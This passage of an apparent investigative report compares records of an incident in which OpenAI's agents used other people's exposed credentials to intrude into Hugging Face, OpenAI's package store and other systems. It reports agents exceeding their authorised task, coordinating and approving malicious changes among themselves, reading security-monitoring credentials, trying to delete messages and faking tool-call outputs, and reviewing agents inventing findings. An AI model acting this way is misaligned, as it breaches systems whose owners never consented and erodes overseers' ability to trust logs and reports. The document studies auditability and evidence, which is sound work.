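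The accounts also disagree on simpler facts. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues count two credentials, while OpenAI counts fourteen. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows commands running with administrator rights on the rented sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. The sandbox's log may contain early commands that OpenAI's records lack, or the companies may have counted different events. Someone with both sets of records could probably find out why the times differ, but the published summaries aren't detailed enough to settle it.

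### Valid credentials without permission

Many of the credentials worked, so Hugging Face's systems accepted requests that no authorised person had approved. Authorisation was still easy to determine because Hugging Face, which owned the systems, called the access unauthorised. Wijk and colleagues also read the agents' instructions, which required them to solve each task only through one specified flaw in the target software.

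The message board made this less clear to the agents. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, who may have treated the assignments as instructions. In one case, a model helping the researchers suggested that an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository might be less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. But those agents had no authority over the repository, so their approval could not authorise the change. An auditor who accepted it as authorisation would have made the same mistake as one who accepts a click in the agent's own chat window.

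### Gaps in the inside records

Although OpenAI gave the researchers unusually broad access, some of the history was missing:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed approximate ones and tested their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- Restarts had removed some recent activity from transcripts, and other transcripts ended early.
- Agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the copy of the message board did not include.
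- At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, among them all the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but do not know what.
- They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's word that no critical step was missing from the preceding days.

The surviving records may also be inaccurate. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again obtained administrator access to the package store. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt, and consider it unlikely that anyone changed the copy in an important way. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. OpenAI reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An auditor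 would want outside evidence to support the tool's entries from that afternoon onwards, although reading the credentials doesn't mean that the agents changed any entries.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. If so, the researchers should also have received the unaffected copy, and comparing the two would have revealed every altered call. The faked calls that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but their automated search missed some, including those by the agent that founded the message board.

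Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for the researchers to read themselves. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but say they could have missed it. Their counts, such as the figure of 700, are therefore less certain than they appear.

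### Incidents that stay out of view

These accounts cover only incidents that somebody noticed. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and run an application on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. It described these actions in its report of 26 August, after the larger July intrusion had led it to search old records. Without that search, they might never have become public. Nobody knows how many similar actions went unnoticed, so the known incidents don't show how often agents do such things or how quickly operators find out.

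Notification can take even longer. An agent accessed Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, on 18 June, but the government was not told until 10 September. An agency that kept its logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries more than three weeks before then.

Outgoing traffic was the first sign of a problem in the UK AI Security Institute's test runs of 25 to 28 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the institute's incident as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

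Most of the evidence also reaches the public through the parties involved. Anthropic disclosed the breaches that became public on 30 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and Hugging Face chose its own forensic specialists. Even the METR and Redwood investigation depended on OpenAI, which selected the period, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers took no payment apart from the computing credits, and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They acknowledge that concern about how the report might affect other developers' willingness to invite investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

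As far as these accounts show, nobody outside the two companies has published a comparison of Hugging Face's original logs with OpenAI's transcripts. The table sorts the answers for OpenAI's four episodes by the source of the evidence, where "inside" means OpenAI's own records and "outside" means another organisation's.

| Episode | Did OpenAI's agents issue the requests? | Did a valid authorisation cover them? | Did the receiving system carry them out? |
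|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on Hugging Face, 26 May | Yes, from inside records | No, from inside records: the agents used other people's exposed credentials | Yes, from inside records of the responses |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package store, 26 June to 5 July | Yes, from inside records | No, from inside records | Yes, from inside records: responders found the changes |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | Yes, from inside and outside records together | No, from outside records, supported by the agents' instructions | Yes for the main steps, from both; the total number of actions is open |
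| Activity in OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Yes, from inside records | No, from inside records | Yes for the main steps, from inside records; whether agents altered any logs is open |

In the second and fourth episodes, OpenAI both operated the agent and owned the receiving system, so the usual outside record did not exist. OpenAI's admissions are credible, but it had more reason to understate the damage, and outsiders have only its word for how much there was. If Hugging Face has kept its logs, they could still provide an outside check on the activity in May.
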